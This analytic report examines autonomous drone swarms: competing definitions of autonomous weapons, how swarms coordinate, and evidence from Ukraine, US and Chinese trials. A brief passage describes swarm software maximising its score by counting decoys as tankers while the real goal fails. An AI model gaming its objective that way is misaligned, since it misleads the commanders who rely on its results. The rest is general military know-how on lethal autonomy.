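# Autonomous drone swarms: whether they choose strategies today, and who answers for the goals they serve

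## What autonomous weapons, swarms, strategies and goals are

An autonomous drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft, boats or ground vehicles that share information, adjust to one another and carry out a task with little steering from people. Weapons that find their own targets are old, but cameras, chips and recognition software now fit into drones cheap enough to use up like ammunition, and some of these drones can divide a job among themselves. Armies have reason to want them because remotely piloted drones tie up people and depend on a radio link that the enemy can jam. A strike by a single remotely piloted drone in Ukraine typically occupies three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

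Such machines raise two separate questions. Do they choose strategies, or only carry out strategies that people have chosen? And who answers for the goals that their violence serves? People can still be answerable for decisions that a machine takes over. A machine may make more and more of the choices in a war, including routes and targets, while a cabinet, a general staff or the head of a militia still sets the war's purpose. Establishing who wanted or ordered a war therefore doesn't settle how much the drones decided, or vice versa.

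"Autonomous", "swarm", "goal" and "strategy" each have more than one meaning in current use, and people who disagree about drones often just mean different things by the same word.

### Three definitions of an autonomous weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) governs how American forces develop and use autonomous weapons. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, "once activated," it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." To engage a target is to attack it. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the revision dropped "human" from the 2012 version's "human operator", but the new text also defines an operator as a person, so little changed.

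The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, however sophisticated its navigation. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank doesn't, because naming a model leaves open which tanks the weapon will hit.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same core definition. ICRC (2026) adds that, after activation, the weapon's surroundings trigger the strike when its sensors detect something that fits a target profile. A target profile is a description of a class of targets, such as fuel tankers, that the weapon's software can recognise. The user therefore does not know in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

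British doctrine used to define autonomy differently. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) described an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system uses that understanding and what it perceives to choose among several courses of action to bring about a desired state. A system that follows predefined rules in response to its sensors was only "automated".

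The Harpy, an Israeli weapon in use since the early 1990s, shows how much these definitions differ. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. It detects radar signals and destroys the transmitter.

The Harpy is "arguably" autonomous under the American definition, according to Noah Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026). The crew chooses an area and a kind of signal, and the munition finds the radar. The qualifier "arguably" is fair because the directive treats a fire-and-forget weapon as semi-autonomous if its crew relies on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view. A Harpy launched at one known radar in an otherwise empty valley might therefore pass as semi-autonomous, but one sent to wait over a whole province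 for any radar to switch on would not. The patrolling Harpy plainly counts as autonomous under the Red Cross definition, since it responds to a sensor reading that fits a profile, at a time and place its user cannot foresee.

Under the British definition of 2017, the Harpy is automated rather than autonomous, because it follows fixed rules and cannot understand why its users want radars destroyed. If the side that launched it had just captured an enemy radar and turned it on for a test, the Harpy would still dive at it, because the signal would match. This definition explains how the ministry could write, more than twenty years after the Harpy appeared, that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist and were unlikely to for many years, "if at all".

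The UK Ministry of Defence has withdrawn that text and replaced it with *UK Air Power* (2022), which adopts NATO's definition of an autonomous system as one that "decides and acts to accomplish desired goals, within defined parameters". This definition no longer includes the requirement for understanding. In 2024 the UK government gave the United Nations a different description of fully autonomous weapons, as those that operate without "context appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility. Britain denies possessing such weapons in all three documents, but the meaning of the denial differs in each.

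Critics of the 2017 wording anticipated this. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, told a parliamentary committee that it seemed to cover only weapons controlled by some highly sophisticated AI that might emerge in the future. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suspect a political purpose, because a state can renounce autonomous weapons without giving anything up if it defines them so narrowly that none exist. They argue that a good definition should leave open whether the thing it defines exists yet.

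Lundgren and Wood criticize the broad definition just as strongly. It includes missile interceptors, radar-seeking missiles and landmines, all of which have existed for decades. (The American directive excludes mines only through a separate clause.) Read literally, it might even cover a propaganda chatbot, which "selects" people online and "engages" them by posting. A regulator who wants to ban something needs a narrower definition. Still, an investigator can check whether a person picked the target after launch, while there is no agreed test for whether a machine understands intent. This report therefore uses the broad definition, in which an "autonomous weapon system" is a weapon that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human action.

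Governments have been moving toward that meaning too. In March 2026 the US Congressional Research Service (2026) wrote that international forums had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood report that a United Nations expert group has since agreed on one. The definition largely follows the American wording but adds that the attack must be able to cause loss of life. They object that this condition barely narrows the definition, since an interceptor aimed only at missiles can also kill people when the debris falls on a town. The American wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

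### What makes a group of drones a swarm

A swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and adjust to one another. People use the word for two other things.

Drones launched together are a salvo rather than a swarm if each flies its own preset route without responding to the others. Russia sent roughly 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones against Ukraine in October 2025, according to CSIS, but the number alone doesn't make them a swarm. Displays in which hundreds of preprogrammed drones form pictures over a stadium aren't swarms either. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher, notes in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026) that visions of Chinese drone clouds over Taiwan sometimes draw on light shows in which every movement was programmed beforehand.

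The other is one person directing many drones. Tollast thinks "single operator, multi-platform" best describes what current technology does, and estimates that one person can now control about a hundred drones. A 2007 study had predicted a maximum of five. This greatly increases the force one soldier can direct, but the drones may still rely on the soldier to coordinate them.

Mass launches, groups directed by one operator, and swarms differ in what happens when the enemy shoots one drone down. In a mass launch, the other drones carry on and the lost drone's target survives. In a group directed by one operator, that person notices the loss and sends a replacement. In a swarm, the remaining drones detect the loss and divide the lost drone's work among themselves. Real systems may combine these arrangements, because an operator may assign some tasks and leave the rest to software. Ukraine's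 Operation Spiderweb of June 2025 sent 117 partly autonomous drones against Russian bombers, and Tollast calls it only "swarm-like".

Software also makes it harder to say which object is the weapon. The program that assigns targets may run on each drone, or on a computer far behind the front that commands all of them. In the CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande argue that the American definition should cover that program as well as the munition, because the lethal choice happens there. Their argument is especially strong for swarms, since a single drone may contain nothing that selects a target.

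Being a swarm and being an autonomous weapon are separate properties. A dozen unarmed drones that divide up a forest to look for a lost hiker are a swarm. An armed swarm may wait for a person to approve every strike. A Harpy selects its own target but operates alone.

The two properties do interact, as an example from Tan shows. A brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. At launch this looks semi-autonomous, because a person has selected a specific target group. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. Tan finds the directive unclear on whether the commander has still selected the targets if the drones then search the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to the original formation. A swarm makes this problem worse than a single missile would, because it can spread out and keep looking.

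### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role rather than the machine's abilities. The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each strike. With a human on the loop, the weapon proceeds unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, a person can neither approve nor stop strikes once the weapon is active.

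Tan matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to what the directive calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons. An operator-supervised weapon counts as autonomous under the American definition, even though a person watches it and can stop it, because it selects and attacks targets unless someone intervenes. The phrase politicians use most often, "human in the loop", never appears in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which was published before the 2023 revision.

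The labels describe how a weapon is used at least as much as the weapon itself. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and says its drones can recognise targets and hunt in coordinated groups. But its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each attack, which puts the operator in the loop. If that is right, changing the settings or orders would move the same aircraft from one category to another.

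An enemy can also change the degree of human control by jamming the radio signal. A supervisor who can halt an attack only by radio is then no longer on the loop, unless the drone breaks off by itself when it loses the signal. Speed has a similar effect. If the drones need two seconds from detection to impact and the supervisor needs five to understand the screen, the supervisor has the formal power to stop them but not enough time to use it.

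### Five levels of decision

Terms like "human in the loop" cover only the period from the detection of a target to the explosion. The question about strategy concerns decisions people made long before that. It helps to separate five levels, which an invented case can illustrate. A small coastal state faces an invasion, and the invader is advancing on its main port, Selin.

1. The goal is the outcome that people use force to bring about. The cabinet wants Selin to remain in its hands.
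2. The strategy is a way of combining the available means to reach the goal against an opponent who responds. The general staff cannot match the invader's tanks, so it decides to starve them of fuel. Infantry will hold the river, drones will attack the supply columns, and diplomats will press a neighbouring country to close its border road. The staff expects the invader to answer with night convoys and decoys, and prepares for both.
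3. The mission plan is the set of tasks, places and times that carries out part of the strategy. A brigade headquarters sends twelve drones to hunt fuel tankers along fifteen kilometres of road between two and four in the morning. Four of them search and eight carry explosives.
4. Target selection is the choice of the particular object or person to strike. The drones find nine vehicles. Their software matches six to the profile of a tanker and picks the second and the fifth.
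5. Movement and timing are the details of the attack. Two drones come in low from the east, four seconds apart, so that the second can correct for what the first one missed.

The software might take on more of these decisions, starting with the approach and the timing, then the choice of trucks. If it were given a wider order, to stop fuel from reaching the front tonight, it would also have to choose the road and the hour, which is mission planning. If the general staff told it only to keep the invader out of Selin, and it chose to target fuel rather than the bridges or the invader's air defences and worked out what to do when the convoys started moving at night, it would be choosing a strategy. In all these cases the cabinet set the goal. The software would be setting the goal only if it replaced that outcome with another, for example by concluding that Selin was not worth holding and directing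 the force toward something else.

This also clears up part of the disagreement over definitions. The American and Red Cross definitions concern the fourth level, target selection. The British definition of 2017, with its "higher-level intent", concerned the second and third. The Harpy is autonomous at the fourth level but not at the second or third. The British test was a poor one for regulating weapons, but anyone who wants to know whether machines choose strategies needs a similar one.

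The borders between levels are not always sharp, because goals nest inside one another. The officer who plans the night's mission treats burning tankers as the goal, while the general staff treats it as a means. Engineers use the word more loosely. Bondar and Mande anticipate a drone that receives a goal and then works out its own route, finds the target and decides how to strike it. In this report, that would be a mission or a single task. Here, "goal" means only the outcome that people use force to bring about, because a looser definition would eventually give every homing missile a goal.

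The goal is also different from an objective function, the numerical score that software is built to maximise as a stand-in for what its makers want. The drones on the road might earn ten points for each tanker destroyed and lose one for each drone lost. They could reach their best score of the war on the night Selin falls, because the invader had already brought up enough fuel or because the software counted decoys as tankers.

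Software can also contribute at the upper levels without any drone being involved. Armed forces use decision-support programs that can generate possible courses of action and rank them for a commander. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) distinguish these programs from autonomous weapons and from swarms, because objections to one kind of system do not always apply to another. In the Selin case, a program at headquarters might have proposed the attack on fuel supplies while the drones only flew where someone sent them. It would then be wrong to credit the swarm with the strategy, even though software had helped to shape it.

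### Two senses of "strategy"

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the field in the 1940s, used "strategy" to mean a plan that specifies a player's move in every situation that could arise, even if it never does. Let *H* be the set of situations a player can tell apart, and let *A(h)* be the set of actions available in each situation *h*. A strategy is then a function *s* that assigns to every *h* in *H* one action *s(h)* from *A(h)*.

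That definition doesn't require a mind. A landmine can distinguish two situations, light pressure and heavy pressure, and in each it can wait or explode. Two actions in each of two situations make 2² = 4 possible strategies: always wait, always explode, explode only under light pressure, or explode only under heavy pressure. The manufacturer built in the last one. A drone that distinguishes ten situations and has three responses to each has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible strategies, and its software contains one of them. In this sense every weapon that reacts to anything follows a strategy, so we learn almost nothing about a swarm from the fact that it follows one.

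Military writers use the word "strategy" differently. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer whose *On War* appeared in the 1830s, defined it as the use of battles to achieve the purpose of the war. Later writers widened the means to include blockades, alliances and threats, but still described someone fitting means to a goal against an opponent who is trying to prevent it. A railway timetable also fits means to an end, but it is a plan rather than a strategy because no opponent is trying to defeat it.

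The landmine has no strategy in this sense. The army that laid it may have one, such as slowing an advance on the left so that the enemy turns right, toward guns already in position. If the enemy clears a path through the minefield, the army has to reconsider its strategy, while the mine keeps following the same rule.

In this report, "strategy" has its military meaning of how to combine the available means to reach a goal against an opponent who responds. A swarm chooses a strategy only if its own software decides this. If engineers or officers decided it beforehand and loaded the resulting rules into the drones, the swarm is carrying out their strategy, however many situations the rules cover.

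## How drones in a swarm coordinate, and what has been used in war

A swarm's software can decide only what its designers have left open, so to tell whether it chooses strategies, we first need to know how its drones coordinate. Engineers use four main methods: flocking, auctions, following a leader, and learned rules. Real systems combine them, and a group may use one method to avoid collisions and another to divide up targets.

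### Four ways to act together

Flocking comes from computer animation. Craig Reynolds, a graphics programmer, described in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (1987) how to animate a flock of birds without drawing a path for each one. Every simulated bird reacts only to its near neighbours and follows three rules: keep clear of them, match their speed and direction, and stay near the middle of them. A drone can do the same by adding up three corrections many times a minute:

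steering = *a* × separation + *b* × alignment + *c* × cohesion

The engineer chooses the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. If a drone is flying at 12 metres per second, its neighbours average 9, and *b* is 0.2, the alignment rule slows it by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 metres per second at the next update. If *c* is too high, the drones bunch up and crash, and if it is too low, the group drifts apart. When the enemy shoots one down, the others close the gap without an order.

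But flocking doesn't assign tasks to the drones in a group. Twelve drones that flocked perfectly over the road to Selin, the invented port in the earlier example, would have no way to allocate the fuel tankers to dive at among themselves.

Drones can divide tasks among themselves by auction. Each drone estimates how well it would do each task and sends the others that number as its bid. In the simplest version, the highest bid wins its task, then the next highest among the remaining drones and tasks, and so on. This is quick but can miss the best overall assignment. Suppose drone A would score 10 on the first task and 9 on the second, while drone B would score 8 and 1. A has the highest bid, so it takes the first task and leaves B with the second, for a total of 11. Swapping the tasks would have given them 17.

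Better auctions put a price on each task and raise it while two drones are bidding for that task. Once the first task's price rises above 1, A does better with the second, and B gets the first. These auctions depend on radio contact, and two drones that cannot reach each other may both register a win and fly to the same place.

Following a leader requires much less communication. One drone, or a person flying one drone, chooses the route and timing, and the rest keep their positions relative to that drone or copy what it does. This makes the swarm dependent on the leader, so engineers usually reduce the risk by assigning a second drone to take over if the first stops transmitting.

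Learned rules come from training instead of being written by an engineer. In reinforcement learning, software flies a very large number of simulated missions, receives a score after each, and shifts toward the behaviour that scored well. This produces a policy, a function that takes in what a drone senses and hears from the others and outputs its next action. Training may produce moves that nobody wrote down, such as a bomber climbing to look around after the scout is lost. An engineer can find out why drone 7 took a task in an auction by reading the bids, but the reason for a learned policy's choice is spread over thousands or millions of numbers. The policy may also fail when the enemy does something the simulation left out. People still decide how missions are scored and build the simulated enemy.

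### Two drones and three places

A hypothetical survey mission shows how much a person can change without altering the software. A commander wants photographs of a bridge, a ford and a rail yard before dawn, and values them at 10, 6 and 4. The commander has two unarmed drones, each with enough battery to photograph one place. Drone A has a 0.5 chance of getting usable pictures of the bridge, 0.9 for the ford and 0.8 for the rail yard. Drone B's chances, in the same order, are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9.

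The software assigns each drone a different task so as to maximise the sum of *v(j)* × *p(i, j)*, where *v(j)* is the value of task *j* and *p(i, j)* is drone *i*'s chance of completing it. There are only six ways to divide the work.

| Drone A | Drone B | Total if the rail yard is worth 4 | Total if the rail yard is worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | ford | 5.0 + 3.0 = 8.0 | 5.0 + 3.0 = 8.0 |
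| bridge | rail yard | 5.0 + 3.6 = 8.6 | 5.0 + 10.8 = 15.8 |
| ford | bridge | 5.4 + 6.0 = **11.4** | 5.4 + 6.0 = 11.4 |
| ford | rail yard | 5.4 + 3.6 = 9.0 | 5.4 + 10.8 = **16.2** |
| rail yard | bridge | 3.2 + 6.0 = 9.2 | 9.6 + 6.0 = 15.6 |
| rail yard | ford | 3.2 + 3.0 = 6.2 | 9.6 + 3.0 = 12.6 |

At first B goes to the bridge and A to the ford. Then the commander hears that the enemy may be unloading ammunition at the rail yard and raises the yard's value to 12. Now B goes to the rail yard, A still goes to the ford, and no drone photographs the bridge. The plan changed because the commander changed a value while the algorithm stayed the same, though an observer on the ground might think the drones had changed their minds about the bridge.

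The commander might also be surprised by how early the switch comes. B leaves the bridge once the rail yard is worth more than about 6.7, even though the bridge, at 10, is still the most important place on the list. The software switches B because it will probably succeed at the rail yard and may well fail at the bridge. A high value may not be enough to get a drone sent to the bridge, so a commander who cannot do without the bridge has to give the software a fixed rule that one drone must go there.

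The best assignment can also change while the commander's values stay the same. If B detects jamming near the bridge under the first set of values, with the rail yard at 4, its software might cut the chance of success there from 0.6 to 0.3. The best split would then be A to the ford and B to the rail yard, with a total of 9.0, so the drones would abandon the bridge. A real swarm could revise its plan this way many times in one flight. The software would be making part of the mission plan, within the commander's list of places and values. It could not add a fourth place, or conclude that photographs were the wrong way to prepare a river crossing.

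With more drones, nobody can check the calculation by eye. There are 239,500,800 ways to give each of ten drones a different one of twelve tasks. Standard algorithms find the best assignment without listing them all, but an officer looking at the result can only judge whether it seems sensible.

### Three patterns for a joint decision

The decision to attack is separate from the division of tasks. In the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), Burak Oktenli, who works on the governance of autonomous systems, describes three ways a swarm can form that decision. He focuses on legal responsibility, which depends on where in each process a human makes a judgment.

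Under the first, the group attacks only when every member's own threshold for a target has been met. Suppose each of three drones mistakes a bus for a tank one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three make that mistake together one time in a thousand. But the group also misses more real tanks than a single drone would. If each drone recognises a real tank nine times in ten, all three agree on it only 73 percent of the time. Assuming independent errors is also optimistic. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* that targeting software can mistake a puddle with a metallic sheen for a vehicle. Three drones running the same software over the same puddle give little more assurance than one.

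In the second pattern, the operation succeeds if enough drones get through, no matter which ones. If ten drones each have a 40 percent chance of reaching their targets and three hits are enough, the operation succeeds about 83 percent of the time, even though on average six of the ten don't get through. In the third pattern, one lead drone coordinates the rest, so an enemy who deceives the leader deceives the whole group.

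Oktenli finds all three kinds of coordination in Ukraine, but his examples fit only loosely. His example of the first is small Ukrainian teams early in the war. People gave the confirmations, so it shows pilots agreeing with each other more than software doing so. His example of the third is Russia's long-range strike packages. Artem Veselov, in Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), finds that individual Russian drones generally keep to assigned routes, though some decoys may relay communications for the others. Neither behavior amounts to followers taking their decisions from a leader.

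Oktenli also stresses that designers fix the rule of composition long before the drones take off, so a commander cannot later point to a human decision that the design never required. Oktenli is right about the rule, but in the survey example the numbers fed into it can change an hour before launch or in flight.

### Spiderweb and the Russian mass attacks

Operation Spiderweb, the most famous drone attack of the war in Ukraine, used hardly any swarm coordination. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine released small drones to strike Russian airbases across several time zones together, after smuggling them close to the bases in wooden containers. Oktenli reports that each of the hundred or so drones had its own pilot. Veselov credits the result to eighteen months of preparation, including target selection, smuggling, deception and timing.

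Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas, told Euromaidan Press that the software aboard the drones in Operation Spiderweb mainly steadied them and supported their operators, and that it did not make decisions about targets. If a drone crashed, another attacked its assigned bomber only if a person arranged it. By this report's definitions, Spiderweb was a coordinated salvo that followed a human strategy. It is still the best evidence that drones can have a strategic effect without forming a swarm.

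Russia's mass attacks are also salvos. Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, told the defence publisher Janes in July 2026 (Rozouvan, *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*) that Russia sends a "combination attack" at least once a week. These attacks combine Shahed-type drones, jet-powered drones, ballistic missiles and loitering munitions. Some carry radios that form a mesh network, passing on messages for one another. Pavlenko insists that this differs from a swarm, because although the Russians may launch hundreds of drones at once, the drones arrive at different times after flying 200 kilometres, which gives the defenders time to react.

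Such attacks can work without coordination in flight. Veselov describes how Russia mixes armed drones with cheap, unarmed decoys and varies their routes and heights, so that Ukraine uses up interceptors on the decoys. People plan this deception before launch. Veselov knows of no public evidence that hundreds of Shaheds have divided targets among themselves or regrouped after losses. Tollast, writing for RUSI, reports signs that Russia uses its drones less efficiently when it launches hundreds at once than when it launches fewer, because it has no planning software with which one team could direct so many.

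Euromaidan Press suggests that Russia may be testing swarm coordination. Observers have seen Russian loitering drones flying in a group of six with distinctive wing markings, each with a good deal of computing power and a mobile-phone modem. The markings and modems are thin evidence, since a modem also lets a person steer each drone from far away.

### Swarmer's drones in Ukraine

The best evidence of real swarms in combat is Ukraine's use of software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company. Ukrainian forces first used it around 2024 to lay mines, and later to attack Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. The Wall Street Journal reported on the software in September 2025. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) summarises that report, and Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* reproduces a long extract.

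A common attack uses three large quadcopters, one to scout and two to bomb, with each bomber able to carry 25 bombs. The operator marks a zone on the map and gives the command to attack once an enemy position comes into view. The scout finds a trench and maps a route to it. The two bombers then settle between themselves which goes first and when it releases its bombs. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the order and timing depend on each bomber's distance from the target, its battery and its remaining bombs, and that the bombers keep attacking until the software recognises the target as destroyed. The drones cannot dodge enemy fire.

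Army crews like Swarmer's system partly because it needs fewer people. A conventional attack of this kind takes nine people, while one with Swarmer's takes three: a planner, a navigator and an operator.

Accounts differ on who picks the target. In the Slashdot extract, the operator gives the command to engage in advance, for whatever enemy position turns up in the zone. In *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the operator orders the strike on targets marked in the scout's video. In *NATO Drones*, Fink and Westlake (2026), who say they develop such systems, describe an operator who confirms the target and makes the final decision to engage. If they are right, a person selects the target and the drones decide only movement and timing. If the Slashdot extract is right, the drones may also choose which trench to hit, which would bring them close to weapons that select their own targets. Both may be right,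 since practice may vary between units or within the same unit from night to night.

The radio link further limits the operator's role. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the operator can abort a mission but can transmit to the drones only once a minute. A quadcopter flying at 15 metres per second covers 900 metres in that time. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) summarises an interview in which Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer's chief executive, says that a pilot can intervene when a single drone goes wrong but cannot do so with a swarm, so the designers must prepare for failures beforehand.

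He compares the operator to an officer who assigns an area to rocket artillery. The operator might send ten drones to find and strike any tanks or jamming equipment within a marked box. He argues that whoever assigned the box remains responsible for making sure that no civilians are in it, and that the drones work through priorities people have set. The comparison is imperfect because the drones search the box for things that look like tanks, which a rocket battery does not do. But in his account people still choose the box and the priorities, as in the survey example.

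One officer told the Wall Street Journal that his unit had used Swarmer's software more than a hundred times, typically with three drones, and that other units had flown as many as eight. By then Swarmer had tested 25 together and was preparing to test 100. The company has since said that real deployments have involved more than ten, according to United24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Swarm Firm Swarmer Eyes Nasdaq IPO*, and Kupriienko told Kryzhanivska that its recent work concerned groups of ten or more small drones. The figure of 690 drones, which also circulates, is how many the software is designed to manage, and nobody has reported a flight of that size.

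The groups are small partly because of the communication they require. Cherevko says Swarmer's drones at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network. If every drone sends a separate update to each of the others, three drones exchange 6 messages a round, 25 exchange 600, and 690 exchange 475,410. Kupriienko defines a swarm as having no leader and every member knowing everything about every other, which creates the hardest version of this problem. Engineers can reduce the traffic by having drones communicate only with their neighbours, but then some drones act on outdated information.

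The three-drone attack may not meet that definition. It has only one scout, and if the enemy shot the scout down before it found the trench, the two bombers probably could not carry on as before.

### Are swarms routine in Ukraine?

Sources disagree about how widely swarms have been used in Ukraine. *Drone Swarms Go to War* calls them "a battlefield staple in Ukraine". The Wall Street Journal's analysts, in the Slashdot extract, more cautiously described the first known routine use of swarms in combat. But Tollast, at RUSI, judged in 2026 that armies had not used swarms "on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields", and Colonel Pavlenko told Rozouvan that swarming software exists but "is not combat proven yet".

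Part of the disagreement is over what "swarm" means. Pavlenko uses it for drones that AI coordinates to strike a target without an operator's involvement. Swarmer's crews include an operator, so none of their attacks meet that definition. Tollast has in mind groups that react to new situations by themselves. Swarmer's bombers do a little of this when one runs low on battery and the other takes its turn.

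The evidence for routine use is weaker than the number of articles suggests. Cherevko, Slashdot and *Drone Swarms Go to War* all draw on the same Wall Street Journal report, whose account of the attacks comes from one unnamed officer and the company that sells the software. A hundred missions with three drones each is 300 drone flights over perhaps a year, a small fraction of the number of Shahed-type drones Russia has launched in a single month.

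Fink and Westlake give a far larger figure, reporting that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. Kryzhanivska reported the same total in May 2026, which would mean well over a hundred missions a day. But "supported" could include missions in which a single drone used the software to navigate without GPS, and neither source reports how many missions involved drones coordinating with one another. Fink and Westlake also want NATO to adopt this kind of technology, so they have a reason to quote the broadest number available.

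Even Kupriienko, who has the most to gain from claiming otherwise, concedes in the interview Kryzhanivska summarises that cooperative autonomy is not yet widespread. Veselov credits Swarmer with real elements of swarm behaviour but concludes that neither side coordinates drones in this way at scale. Tollast's judgement about scale therefore holds, and the claim that swarms are a battlefield staple is wrong. Some Ukrainian units do seem to use groups of three to eight drones, and lately perhaps a few more, that coordinate the order and timing of an attack. Pavlenko's "not combat proven" is too strong for those small groups but fair for anything larger.

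The more modest technology that Tollast describes, in which one person directs many drones, is spreading through supply runs. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area and the software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with a click and flies each by hand only in the last minutes. One assault battalion using the system at the front doubled its cargo deliveries within a month. The ministry doesn't describe the drones reassigning work among themselves, so this is group control rather than a swarm.

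### Trials in the United States and China

Outside Ukraine the evidence consists mostly of trials, which have long been ahead of combat use. Tollast traces the American trials to experiments at MIT in 2006, which took weeks to plan and used a computer on the ground to make the decisions for a few drones. In 2015 researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School controlled 50 drones from one ground station. In late 2016 the American military released about 100 small Perdix drones from the air. That is several times the largest group credibly reported in an attack in Ukraine, even ten years later. Unlike forces in combat, the people running a trial don't face an enemy jamming the radio or have to replace the drones by the following night.

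The current American effort concentrates on software. In January 2026 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, opened a competition called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. The department asked companies for software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed air, land and sea vehicles from any manufacturer. The officers in charge put the operator "at the center". The department announced in November that the programme had advanced, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), and it will publish results when the competition ends. Until then there is no public measure of how many vehicles one person managed or how much the vehicles decided for themselves.

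Chinese trials have involved larger groups. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025) describes them, drawing on Chinese military journals and state media. In a test reported in 2020, the state-owned electronics company CETC used a truck that could launch 48 fixed-wing drones at a time, and also released drones from a helicopter. The drones changed formation, watched the ground and made precision strikes. In 2021, CETC tested a launcher for up to 200 drones. Wang Mingliang, a Chinese air force professor, called that test an important step toward a "true swarm", which implies that he didn't think China had one yet.

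In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that a single soldier at the National University of Defense Technology could control more than 200 drones, with algorithms assigning tasks and moving drones between reconnaissance, diversion and attack (Morris, Gao and Cheng 2026, *PLA Watch*). In another broadcast, CETC's engineers claimed that one person can control 96 drones and that the drones finish their mission together even with no signal (Hosford 2026, *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*). Hosford thinks that similar claims from China's civilian drone industry make this more credible. The civilian claims make it plausible that Chinese firms are working on the problem, but they are also untested, so they don't verify what CETC's engineers said.

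A televised launch shows that a truck can put dozens of drones into the air quickly, but not whether the drones are following a script or could redistribute their work if gunfire destroyed a third of them. The Washington Times (2025) reported in April 2025 that the analysts John Chen and Emilie Stewart had looked for units with such systems. They found many prototypes but "no public evidence" that any had become fully operational with ordinary Chinese units. That finding predates the 2026 broadcasts. Ditter (2025), in *China Readies Drone Swarms for Future War*, considers it "very much speculative" whether a force without experience of modern war can absorb the newest technology or afford it in large numbers. The clearest Chinese use of swarms outside a test came in July 2026, when meteorologists sent them to observe Typhoon Noul as it came ashore.

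CETC may be the most informative Chinese source, because it admits to gaps it would have reason to hide. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, reports for the state newspaper Global Times on an article in which the company's research institute warns that a spectacle of hundreds of drones "is not the same as being combat-effective". The institute considers swarms of identical drones mature, able to recover from losses and broken links. It still sees problems in getting mixed groups to work together under heavy jamming and in spotting small targets against a cluttered background. If the engineers' 96 drones were all of one type, their claim about flying without a signal is consistent with this assessment.

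The institute claims to have fully mastered how large groups of fixed-wing drones change formation, plan routes and reassign tasks. It reports that its swarms have begun to improve through reinforcement learning but do not yet keep learning on their own during operations. It says its engineers are still exploring how swarms could invent new tactics against an opponent who adapts.

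## Drones that have selected their own targets

Swarmer, whose software coordinates Ukraine's small swarms, insists that human operators must authorise any attack, according to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. Other drones have reportedly chosen targets after their operators lost or gave up contact with them. There are few such cases, and nearly everything known about the combat cases comes from one side of the war or from someone in the drone industry.

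### Why jamming pushes the choice onto the drone

The pilot of an ordinary attack drone chooses a target and steers by watching the drone's video, so a jammer that cuts the radio link prevents the pilot from doing either. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes how both armies in Ukraine have worked since about 2023 on using machine vision to solve this problem. The operator picks a vehicle on the screen, the software stores its image, and the drone follows the vehicle even if the link drops. The software doesn't need to distinguish a tank from a tractor, because a person has already selected the target.

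This works only if the link lasts until the operator has found a target. The head of a Ukrainian drone company complained in 2024 that Russia was placing its jammers along the front line rather than beside likely targets, which made it hard to stay connected to a drone after launch. A drone cut off that early can still fly to coordinates entered beforehand, but that doesn't help if the target has moved. The alternative is software that looks for a target when the drone arrives.

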